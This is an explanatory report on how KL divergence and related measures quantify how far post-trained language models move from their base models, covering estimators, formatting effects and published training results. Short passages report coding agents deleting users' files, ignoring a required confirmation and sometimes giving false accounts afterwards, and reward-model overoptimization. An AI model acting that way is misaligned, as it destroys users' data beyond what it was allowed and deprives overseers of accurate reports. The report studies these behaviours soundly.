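# Measuring How Far Post-Trained Language Models Have Moved from Their Base Models

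## Base models, post-training and the question of distance

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train chat assistants and reasoning models in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text, mostly written by people, and the result is a base model. All later training is post-training, which turns the base model into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and carries out tasks on a computer.

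Researchers have practical reasons to measure how far post-training moves a model from its base. Too much movement during reinforcement learning can reduce the output to nonsense, and movement also tends to accompany the loss of older skills. A more ambitious but much less settled reason is that base models learn from human writing, so some people expect a model that stays close to its base to keep ordinary human dispositions, including concern for consequences that the instruction does not mention. Whether the measurements can support this expectation depends on what they compare.

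### What a language model outputs

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", a good model might assign 0.9 to "Paris", 0.02 to "a" (as in "a city of two million") and the rest to tens of thousands of other tokens. These figures are invented, but the shape of the distribution is typical. To produce text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

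Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of its next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the network assigns high probability to the training text. Two models can both answer "Paris" even if one gives it a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.6, so comparing single answers misses differences that are visible in the models' probability distributions.

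A base model uses this machinery to continue whatever text it receives. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, plant breeders' rights and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the same Llama 3.1 family, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact available, but they produced different kinds of document around it.

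### One prompt through the stages

In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then a question about Italy. This is a sensible prediction because a page with one quiz question often has more.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers wrap each prompt in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and train the model to imitate example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but on different text. When asked for the capital of France, the model now answers, "The capital of France is Paris," because probability at the start of the assistant's turn has moved away from the opening of another question and towards the opening of an answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern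 for later recipes, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, according to Lambert. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

Preference tuning works on whole responses. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the Paris question, perhaps the bare sentence and a version that adds a line about the Seine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The probability that response A beats response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then generates responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely while penalizing movement away from a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability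 of the preferred answer against the rejected one, with both measured relative to a reference model.

Preference tuning can change little besides length, tone and layout when the question is this simple. Lambert gives a longer example in which two versions of Tülu 3 70B explain what RLHF is. The SFT version wrote four plain paragraphs, while the DPO version gave similar information at greater length, with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges.

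In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the model's answer is right. For the Paris question, it would give a reward of one if the answer contained "Paris" and zero otherwise. The model would learn almost nothing from this question because it already answers correctly nearly every time, so developers use hard mathematics and coding problems instead. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and training reinforces the attempts that end in a correct result.

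Not every recipe keeps this order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open family of models whose main versions go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) analyses stage by stage, by contrast had reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous, had a small SFT stage, large-scale reinforcement learning, SFT on about 800,000 samples and then more reinforcement learning. In several 2026 recipes, developers train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then distil them into one.

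Post-training has also grown relative to pretraining, so a small distance measured in a 2023 model is weak evidence about a model from late 2026. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert has long favoured the "elicitation" view, that post-training mostly draws out what the base model could already do, but now expects it to hold only for lighter post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, likewise expect heavier post-training to make models less similar to their bases.

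### Dispositions, and an agent told to clear disk space

A disposition is a stable tendency to act or judge in a certain way across many situations. Suppose someone tells an agent, meaning a model that can run commands on a computer, to free up disk space. They don't mention the family photographs, the only copy of a thesis or the backups that a colleague relies on. Most people would leave these files alone or ask first without being told to, even though deleting the biggest folders would free up space faster. A model has a disposition of concern for unmentioned consequences if it tends to spare the photographs and also holds back in situations that look quite different, such as restarting a server that other people are using.

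TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that a developer asked Google's coding agent to clear a project's cache, and the agent accidentally deleted the whole D: drive. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model had tried to redefine the computer's setting for the home folder to create a temporary directory, and had deleted the real home folder by mistake. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake". Like a person's typing error, a botched command shows poor execution rather than indifference to the files.

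*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed reports of agents damaging files and found that 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. These are shares of reported incidents, so they don't show how often agents behave well.

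Controlled tests come closer to measuring the disposition itself. One scenario in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) is almost exactly the disk-space case. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to list old files but not to delete any without explicit confirmation. The user asked what would free the most space, mentioned that some files might still be needed for audits, and then told the agent to remove the largest, longest-unused batch. The agent removed the files without confirming which ones the user meant. Because it had been given an explicit rule, the test partly measures obedience. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) instead gives agents harmless but incomplete instructions, so they have to decide whether to act, on what, and how far. Even a clean result on such a test would describe only the finished model, so measuring the effect of post-training also requires testing the base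 model or an earlier checkpoint.

A base model might contain something like concern because, as Marks and colleagues argue, predicting human writing well requires modeling the people in it, including their goals and dispositions. In their example story, Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the job himself. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had David write a lukewarm one. In their view, post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can portray. The story also shows the limit of this idea, because David is inconsiderate. Human writing contains careless and selfish people as well as thoughtful ones, and a base model can continue the text of any of them.

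The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* starts from an old thought experiment in which a device is told to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does it by blowing the building up. Such solutions seemed common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and rare in language models, and the post asks whether small, controlled departures from a sound starting point are part of the reason. A sceptical reply argues that the usual penalty works sentence by sentence, so it keeps the prose natural but leaves the plan that the prose describes largely unconstrained.

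### Choices behind every measurement

Any figure for distance depends on the choice of starting model, which is frequently not the base. Lambert notes that the reference model in RLHF is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. This is easy to miss because the terminology varies. In *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies his book, one of Lambert's slides says the penalty keeps the model close to "the base model", while others use the model after SFT as the reference. In the Olmo 3 Think line, measuring across the RLVR stage alone leaves out the changes made by SFT and DPO. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models avoid this problem because Ettinger and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning directly from the base.

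A base model may already have been trained on instruction data. Olmo 3's base model had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of midtraining, a late phase on selected data in which the developers deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning. A chat model will probably look closer to that base than to a checkpoint from before midtraining. Sometimes no comparison with the base is possible because the developers never released it, as with Qwen3 32B.

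The measured distance also depends on which model wrote the text used for the comparison. If the tuned model writes "The capital of France is Paris" and the base model scores it, the base may give the opening "The" a low probability because another question was a likelier continuation. After "The capital of France is", however, both models will give "Paris" a high probability. If the base model instead writes its list of quiz questions and the tuned model scores that, nearly every new question will have a low probability as an assistant's reply. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is computed on text from the model being trained. It therefore rises sharply when that model gives high probability to something the reference model finds improbable, but responses that the base often gave and the tuned model has dropped will rarely appear in the sample.

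Prompts can matter as much as either of these. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, and it produced the closing code of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. Conversely, a base model will act as a passable assistant if the prompt is laid out as a dialogue that already contains some helpful exchanges. So the measured distance between the same two models can be very different with and without chat formatting.

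Leaving out the chat format doesn't always bring back base-like behaviour. In another of their experiments, the text was a user's message saying that the assistant would work out a dice probability if a coin landed heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. Asked to continue the user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 put 88% on heads and 1% on tails. Over 50 variants, with different tasks and the sides swapped, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. An average over ordinary prompts could easily miss that difference. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) measured distance on prompts from the new task a model was learning. That suits its question about forgetting, but distance on mathematics problems is weak evidence of what an agent will do with somebody's photographs.

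The measures fall into four families. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two models give to text drawn from one of them, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Token-by-token comparison shows where in a text the changes occur, often using base rank, which is the position of the tuned model's chosen token in the base model's ranking. Measures of entropy and diversity track how spread out a model's probabilities are and how much its responses to the same prompt vary. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and post-training can improve or worsen it. Researchers can also measure changes in the weights, but this report is concerned with behaviour, and *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* points out that a small change in weights can have a very large effect on what a model does.

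## KL divergence between two language models and how it is estimated

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

where the sum runs over every outcome y. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's two probabilities, weighted by how often P produces that outcome. The total is zero if the distributions match and positive if they differ, although single terms can be negative. Because the model on the left supplies the weights, the order of the two models matters.

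### The two directions

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens. After some prompt, the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.2, while the tuned model gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Then

KL(tuned ‖ base) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(base ‖ tuned) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.52 nats

Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of his course that KL isn't a true metric, though people often call it a distance. A true metric is the same in both directions, and KL generally isn't.

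The gap between the two numbers can be far larger than this. Suppose more training lowers the tuned model's probability of "maybe" from 0.05 to 0.0001 and gives the difference to "no". KL(tuned ‖ base) rises only from 0.37 to 0.42 nats, because the tuned model now almost never produces "maybe". KL(base ‖ tuned) triples to 1.56 nats, and it would be infinite if the probability of "maybe" fell to exactly zero. KL(base ‖ tuned) is therefore the better measure of whether post-training has removed outputs the base model used to produce.

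The reinforcement learning literature calls KL(tuned ‖ base) the reverse KL, and the usual training penalty uses this direction. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain the choice by noting that the reverse penalty lets a model concentrate on a narrow set of high-reward responses, whereas the forward penalty tends to keep probability on everything the base model might produce, with some loss of performance. The reverse KL is also more practical because training already generates text from the tuned model, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, note that the forward KL is hard to estimate from such text.

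Studies of finished models don't all follow this convention. Shenfeld and colleagues related forgetting to KL(starting model ‖ tuned model), which reverses the direction used in the training penalty. *Features as Rewards* (2026) measured both directions, each on text generated by the model on the left of the formula. Two published figures may therefore differ only because they were computed in different directions.

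### From one token to a whole response

For a whole response, the outcomes in the formula are complete strings of tokens. The chain rule breaks this unmanageable sum into single steps:

KL(P ‖ Q) = average over responses from P of [ KL at token 1 + KL at token 2 + … + KL at the end marker ]

The term at each position is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions given the same preceding text. The rule requires both models to split text into tokens and end responses in the same way.

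Extending the three-token example by one step shows the weighting. Suppose the next distributions differ by 0.02 nats after "yes", 0.30 after "no" and 0.10 after "maybe". The tuned model chooses "yes" 90% of the time and the other two 5% each, so the total is 0.37 + 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.41 nats. The large disagreement after "no" adds only 0.015 nats because the tuned model rarely chooses "no".

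The per-token terms add up, so the total divergence depends heavily on response length. An average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 100-token answer and 50 nats over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. At 50 nats, the tuned model typically assigns its own response a probability about 5 × 10²¹ times as high as the base model does, even though the two nearly agree at the average position. If one study reports 0.05 nats per token and another reports 5 nats per response, the movements could be equal or differ by a factor of ten, so readers need the response lengths to compare them.

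*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives a bound that shows how quickly a small KL per token adds up over a response. The bound applies to any score from 0 to 1 for how similar two responses are, averaged over pairs of responses that one model gives to the same prompt. Two models' averages can differ by at most the square root of the KL between the models. Since the averages can never differ by more than 1, the bound is useless once the KL over the whole response reaches one nat. At 0.05 nats per token, that takes 20 tokens.

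Per-token figures also depend on how the values are combined. Suppose a ten-token answer has a total KL of 2 nats and a 1,000-token answer has 20. Dividing the combined 22 nats by all 1,010 tokens gives about 0.02 nats per token, while averaging the two answers' per-token rates gives 0.11. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), which compares one model's predictions for the same text in different conversational roles, instead takes the median over positions. The median can be near zero even if the predictions at a few positions have changed completely.

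*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines the KL between two models as the KL for each prompt, averaged over a fixed distribution of prompts.

### Plain Monte Carlo

Nobody can compute the sum over all responses for real models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of just ten tokens. Researchers estimate the sum from samples, and the simplest method, plain Monte Carlo, takes only a few lines of code in Lambert's lecture. The tuned model generates a response, and the software adds up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the tokens in it. The tuned model's total minus the base model's total is one estimate of KL(tuned ‖ base), and averaging over many responses reduces the noise.

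This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over many repetitions, but it can be badly wrong on a small sample. In the three-token example, a draw of "yes" contributes ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, while "no" contributes −1.79 and "maybe" −1.39. The average of five draws is negative if at least two of them aren't "yes", which happens about 8% of the time. The true KL can't be negative, so such an estimate is obviously wrong, and it can cause problems in training code that requires a positive number.

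The text has to come from the model on the left of the formula. If the base model supplied the tokens in the example and the software still averaged ln(tuned/base), the result would approach −0.52, the negative of the KL divergence in the other direction. The mistake is visible here because KL divergence can't be negative, but it would be harder to notice with some other estimators.

### Schulman's control variate

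Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, reduced the noise with a control variate, an extra quantity whose average is known and which tends to rise when the main estimate falls. Write r for the base model's probability of a sampled item divided by the tuned model's. Over samples from the tuned model, r averages 1, so r − 1 averages zero, and adding any multiple of it leaves the expected answer unchanged:

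estimate = −ln r + α(r − 1)

With α = 0, this is plain Monte Carlo, which Schulman calls k1. Schulman's k3 sets α = 1, giving r − 1 − ln r, which is never negative because ln r is never larger than r − 1. A third estimator, k2, is half the square of ln r. It is biased but works well if the two distributions are close. The distributions in the three-token example are not close, and k2 averages 0.28 nats instead of 0.37.

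| | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | Average over the tuned model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Tuned probability | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.79 | −1.39 | 0.37 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 3.21 | 1.61 | 0.37 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the two distributions nearly coincided, with a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single k1 estimate was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k3. When they were further apart, with a true KL of 0.5, the ratios were 2 for k1 and 1.7 for k3. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2, and k3 has since spread through open-source training libraries.

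The three-token example shows why this isn't a safe general rule. The standard deviation of a single draw is 0.66 for k1 and 0.73 for k3, so the correction slightly increases the spread here. Setting α to 0.47 would reduce the standard deviation to 0.09, but finding that value requires knowing both distributions or estimating it from a pilot sample.

Liu and colleagues warn that k3 can have severe bias and infinite variance if the two distributions differ much in their tails or in which outcomes they allow. For example, if the tuned model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, "no" 0.1 and "maybe" 0, the true KL(tuned ‖ base) would be 0.42, but k3 would average 0.22. Samples from the tuned model would never include "maybe", so r would average 0.8 instead of 1. Software that cuts off unlikely tokens when it generates text can create this situation.

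k3 also makes it harder to notice that the text came from the wrong model. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that when tokens come from any source other than the correct model, the result stays non-negative but no longer estimates either KL. If the base model supplied the tokens in the example, k3 would average 1.36 nats, which looks plausible but matches neither 0.37 nor 0.52.

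### The Rao-Blackwellized estimator and the film reviews

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, remove part of the randomness from the estimate. Their method still samples responses from the tuned model, but uses them only as contexts. At each position, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then adds up the results. This is a form of Rao-Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given something already known and can't increase the variance.

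In the two-step version of the three-token example, the first position contributes 0.37 nats whatever token the model draws. The total estimate is 0.39 after "yes", 0.67 after "no" and 0.47 after "maybe". Weighted by the probability of each token, these average to the correct 0.41. The estimate can never be negative. Since each model already produces a full next-token distribution at every step, the method's running time grows at the same rate as plain Monte Carlo's.

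Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They started with a version already fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, so the experiment didn't measure movement from the original base. They then used DPO to make its reviews more positive. To create the training pairs, the model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive one in each of the six possible pairs. To estimate the KL divergence, they used the first two to eight tokens of 512 other reviews as prompts and generated 4,000 continuations of each with the tuned model. They then checked how much the estimates varied with only one, five or ten continuations per prompt.

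| Estimator | One continuation per prompt | Ten per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, α = 1 (k3) | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate, α from a pilot sample | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Occasional negative reviews caused the trouble with k3. The starting model assigned them quite a high probability, but the tuned model almost never wrote them, so r became enormous whenever one appeared. For some prompts the variance could be unbounded, and the calculation became numerically unstable, which is why k3 came out at 6.28 even though it is unbiased in theory.

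For measuring a finished model, the result is stronger evidence against using k3 than against using plain Monte Carlo. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator reduced the spread by roughly as much as doubling the sample would. That is useful, but plain Monte Carlo was already within about 2.5% using one continuation for each of 512 prompts. Estimates from a current model's long reasoning traces would probably be noisier, since each trace adds up many more log-ratios.

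The evidence for using the new estimator in training is more mixed. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of the two methods, and the Rao-Blackwellized method produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) tried the same kind of estimator for a different training objective and found no measurable gain to justify the extra complexity.

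A good estimator of KL can still make a poor training penalty. Training uses the penalty's gradient, which describes how small changes to the weights alter the penalty. Liu and colleagues show that putting k1 directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, gives a gradient that averages zero and doesn't depend on the reference model. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, subtracting k1 from the reward was stable, but subtracting k3 instead led to collapse. Two developers can therefore report a "KL penalty" of the same nominal strength but have restrained their models quite differently.

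### Shortcuts with less computation

Storing a full distribution at every position takes a lot of memory. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes two ways to reduce this: scoring only the sampled token, or restricting the sum to the k most probable tokens. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used the top 20 tokens. A short list can miss rare tokens, which can make KL(base ‖ tuned) very large.

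To compare many models, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* scores the same text with all of them and approximates the KL between any two by half the variance of their log-ratios. This takes little compute because no model has to generate new text for each comparison. The approximation is crude for models that are far apart. In the three-token example, it gives 0.22 nats on text from the tuned model, where the exact value is 0.37, and 0.62 on text from the base, where the exact value is 0.52.

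### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Some researchers avoid the question of direction by comparing each model with the average of the two. If M gives every token the mean of its base and tuned probabilities, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ KL(base ‖ M) + ½ KL(tuned ‖ M)

In the three-token example, M is 0.7, 0.175 and 0.125, and JS is about 0.10 nats in either order. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a token-level study of reinforcement learning by a team at Alibaba, uses JS because it is symmetric, bounded and always finite. JS can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions don't dominate an average. It stays finite even when one model gives a token zero probability, which happens often in this study because it removes unlikely tokens from the distributions before comparing them.

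Because JS has an upper limit, it barely changes when a rare behaviour disappears entirely. Reducing the tuned model's probability of "maybe" from 0.0001 to zero makes KL(base ‖ tuned) infinite but leaves JS at about 0.12. JS also lacks KL's simple chain rule, so its values at each position can't be added to give the value for a whole response. A thousand positions at 0.01 nats each would sum to 10 nats, far above the maximum JS for the response. JS is therefore useful for finding where in a text two models disagree, but KL is better for computing a total over the response.

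### Formatting tokens the base model never learned

The markers in a chat template are special tokens with their own entries in the vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found that many models include special tokens that were never trained, often so that developers can fine-tune later without changing the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. It also found that many special tokens that should be untrained seem to have appeared in the training text, probably in code and in guides about language models. How well a base model handles a chat template therefore depends partly on whether its training data happened to include the template's special tokens.

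*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports an extreme case. Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, a diffusion model, represents its chat markers as all-zero vectors. It can't tell where the user's turn ends, so it writes out the role labels as ordinary text and repeats them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found the problem in a conventional model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which couldn't parse the chat template's tokens. They therefore gave the base model raw prompts and the post-trained model formatted ones. They acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the template.

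A single marker, such as the one that ends a turn, can dominate a KL measurement even though it shows only that the base model hasn't learned to use it. Suppose the tuned model assigns the end-of-turn marker a probability of 0.9 where the base model assigns it one in a million. That token contributes 0.9 × ln(900,000), or about 12 nats, as much as roughly 250 ordinary tokens at 0.05 nats each.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* deletes output markers from each next-token distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Markers in the prompt remain, and they can still distort the base model's predictions for everything that follows. Another option is to drop the template. *LLM DNA* (2025), which identifies related models from their responses, became 1–3% more accurate when chat models received raw prompts, as their base models did. But the comparison then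 no longer describes the chat model as people normally use it.

Formatting also affects KL. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* searched for the positions where two models disagreed most, relative to how uncertain they both were. It mainly found differences such as a heading in one response and bold text in the other, and did not find more interesting differences in behaviour.

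The most convincing check is to repeat a comparison in several formats. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested which model in each of 120 pairs, one base and one post-trained, more accurately predicted people's choices in bargaining and other repeated games. With each model in its native format, the base model won 9.7 times as often as its partner. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. The base models were ahead in all three setups, but the size of their advantage may depend on the format, since the ratio fell by almost half when both models received the same prompt.

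## KL values reported for trained models, and whether they predict forgetting

The best-known KL figures for language models come from reinforcement learning, because training software that applies a KL penalty has to compute the divergence. Most of them measure distance from a model that had already had some post-training. They are useful for comparing runs, but much less useful for estimating how far a finished assistant is from its base.

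### The square-root relation in early RLHF

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described how Anthropic trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. A reward model scored each response, and training maximized

score − 0.001 × KL(trained ‖ starting)

The KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely lowered the score by more than 0.1 points. Under the logistic rule for reward models, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another should win about 52.5% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty had very little effect during most of training and might be unnecessary.

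They also found that the score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL, so going from 1 to 4 nats raised the score about as much as going from 4 to 9.

Their explanation is that KL grows with the square of a small change, while reward grows with the change itself. Suppose half of a model's answers are good. Raising the share to 51% takes about 0.0002 nats, and raising it to 52% takes about 0.0008. The gain doubles, but the KL quadruples. In general, if training changes the probability of response y from π(y) to π(y) + δ(y), then for small changes

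KL ≈ ½ Σ δ(y)² / π(y)

The terms linear in δ cancel because the changes δ(y) must sum to zero. But the average reward changes by Σ δ(y) × r(y), and there is no reason to expect this sum to be zero, since nobody had optimized the starting model for this reward.

Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF stays in the region of small changes. More speculatively, they suggested that training in this region might concentrate a model on behaviour it already has rather than teach it something new. If so, the elicitation view could be expressed in terms of KL.

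A straight line on a plot of average score against √KL is only weak evidence that a model has changed little, because large changes can produce the same line. Suppose the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training reweights each response by an exponential function of its score, which is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. The average score then rises by exactly √(2 × KL), however large the KL is. At 50 nats it would rise by ten standard deviations, far above the scores of almost all responses the starting model would write.

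Some of the later reward was also illusory. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two reward models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other.

The 52-billion-parameter runs started from a context-distilled model, which had learned to behave without a prompt much as it previously behaved with one. Bai and colleagues regarded context distillation as close to simple prompting. But a prompt can change a base model's output a great deal, and the figure of 100 nats excludes that change.

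### Best-of-n sampling

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning with a simpler way to raise reward. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The weights stay the same, but the chosen responses follow a new distribution, and its distance from the original has a formula:

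KL(best-of-n ‖ original) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

A response that scores higher than a fraction F of everything the model might write is selected only if the other n − 1 responses all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × Fⁿ⁻¹. The log of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln F. Among selected responses, ln F averages −1/n, which gives the KL formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Sampling n responses from a model and keeping the best one gives a KL from that model of log n − (n − 1)/n nats. This is 0.19 nats for the best of 2, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. The formula assumes that no two responses are identical or have the same score. In practice it gives an upper limit, since a model that always gives the same answer, for example, has a true KL of zero even for the best of 1,000.

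Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from most of those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy and watched what happened to the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that these curves fitted well:

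best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early benefit, and β describes how quickly the model starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes. In both cases the gold score rises and later falls. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that movement may have been unrelated to the reward, since a model can change its wording in ways the reward model ignores. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score rather than KL. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare the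 amount of optimization across methods, partly because a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

KL was more informative within one method. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. Adding an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

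Their models had also been through SFT on human-written demonstrations before any of these measurements began, so the measurements leave out how far SFT moved the models from the base. That distance can't be added to the reported values, because the KL values of separate stages don't sum to the KL between the base and final models. If a second stage exactly undid the first, each stage would have a positive KL, but the KL between the base and final models would be zero.

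### Training without a KL penalty

Many newer recipes have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an open system for training reasoning models without one. The researchers argue that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, but that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. They also use verifiable rewards, which are less exploitable than a learned reward model, and this removes one of the main reasons for a penalty.

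Training without a KL penalty in *DAPO* raised the Qwen2.5-32B base model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from almost 0% to 50%. This is good evidence that training can work without the penalty, but not that removing it helped, because the paper's breakdown of gains covers five other techniques and not this one.

Ettinger and colleagues also left the KL penalty out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. They described this as common practice, said it allows less restricted updates, and reported that it did not cause over-optimization or instability.

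The clipping rule in *DAPO* restrains how far such training moves a model on each batch, but it doesn't cap the total distance. The model gets no further credit for raising a token's probability more than 28% above its value in the model that wrote the current batch. However, an increase of 28% on each of ten batches would raise a token's probability from 1% to almost 12%.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that without the KL penalty, the training objective makes no reference to the base model. Training can then cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities while a model learns something new.

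Experiments give only limited support to the worry that training without a KL penalty increases forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 and with no penalty. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The balance between new skills gained and old ones lost was similar either way, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports no large drop in performance on image tasks after removing the penalty.

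*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) still used a KL penalty of 0.001 when training language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also reports that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when rewards were sparse, but this is little evidence about the value of staying near a base model, because those models were trained from scratch and the penalty, when used, kept them close to a recent snapshot of themselves.

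Training without the KL penalty doesn't require a reference model, so the KL from the starting model is no longer computed during training, and researchers have to choose to measure it.

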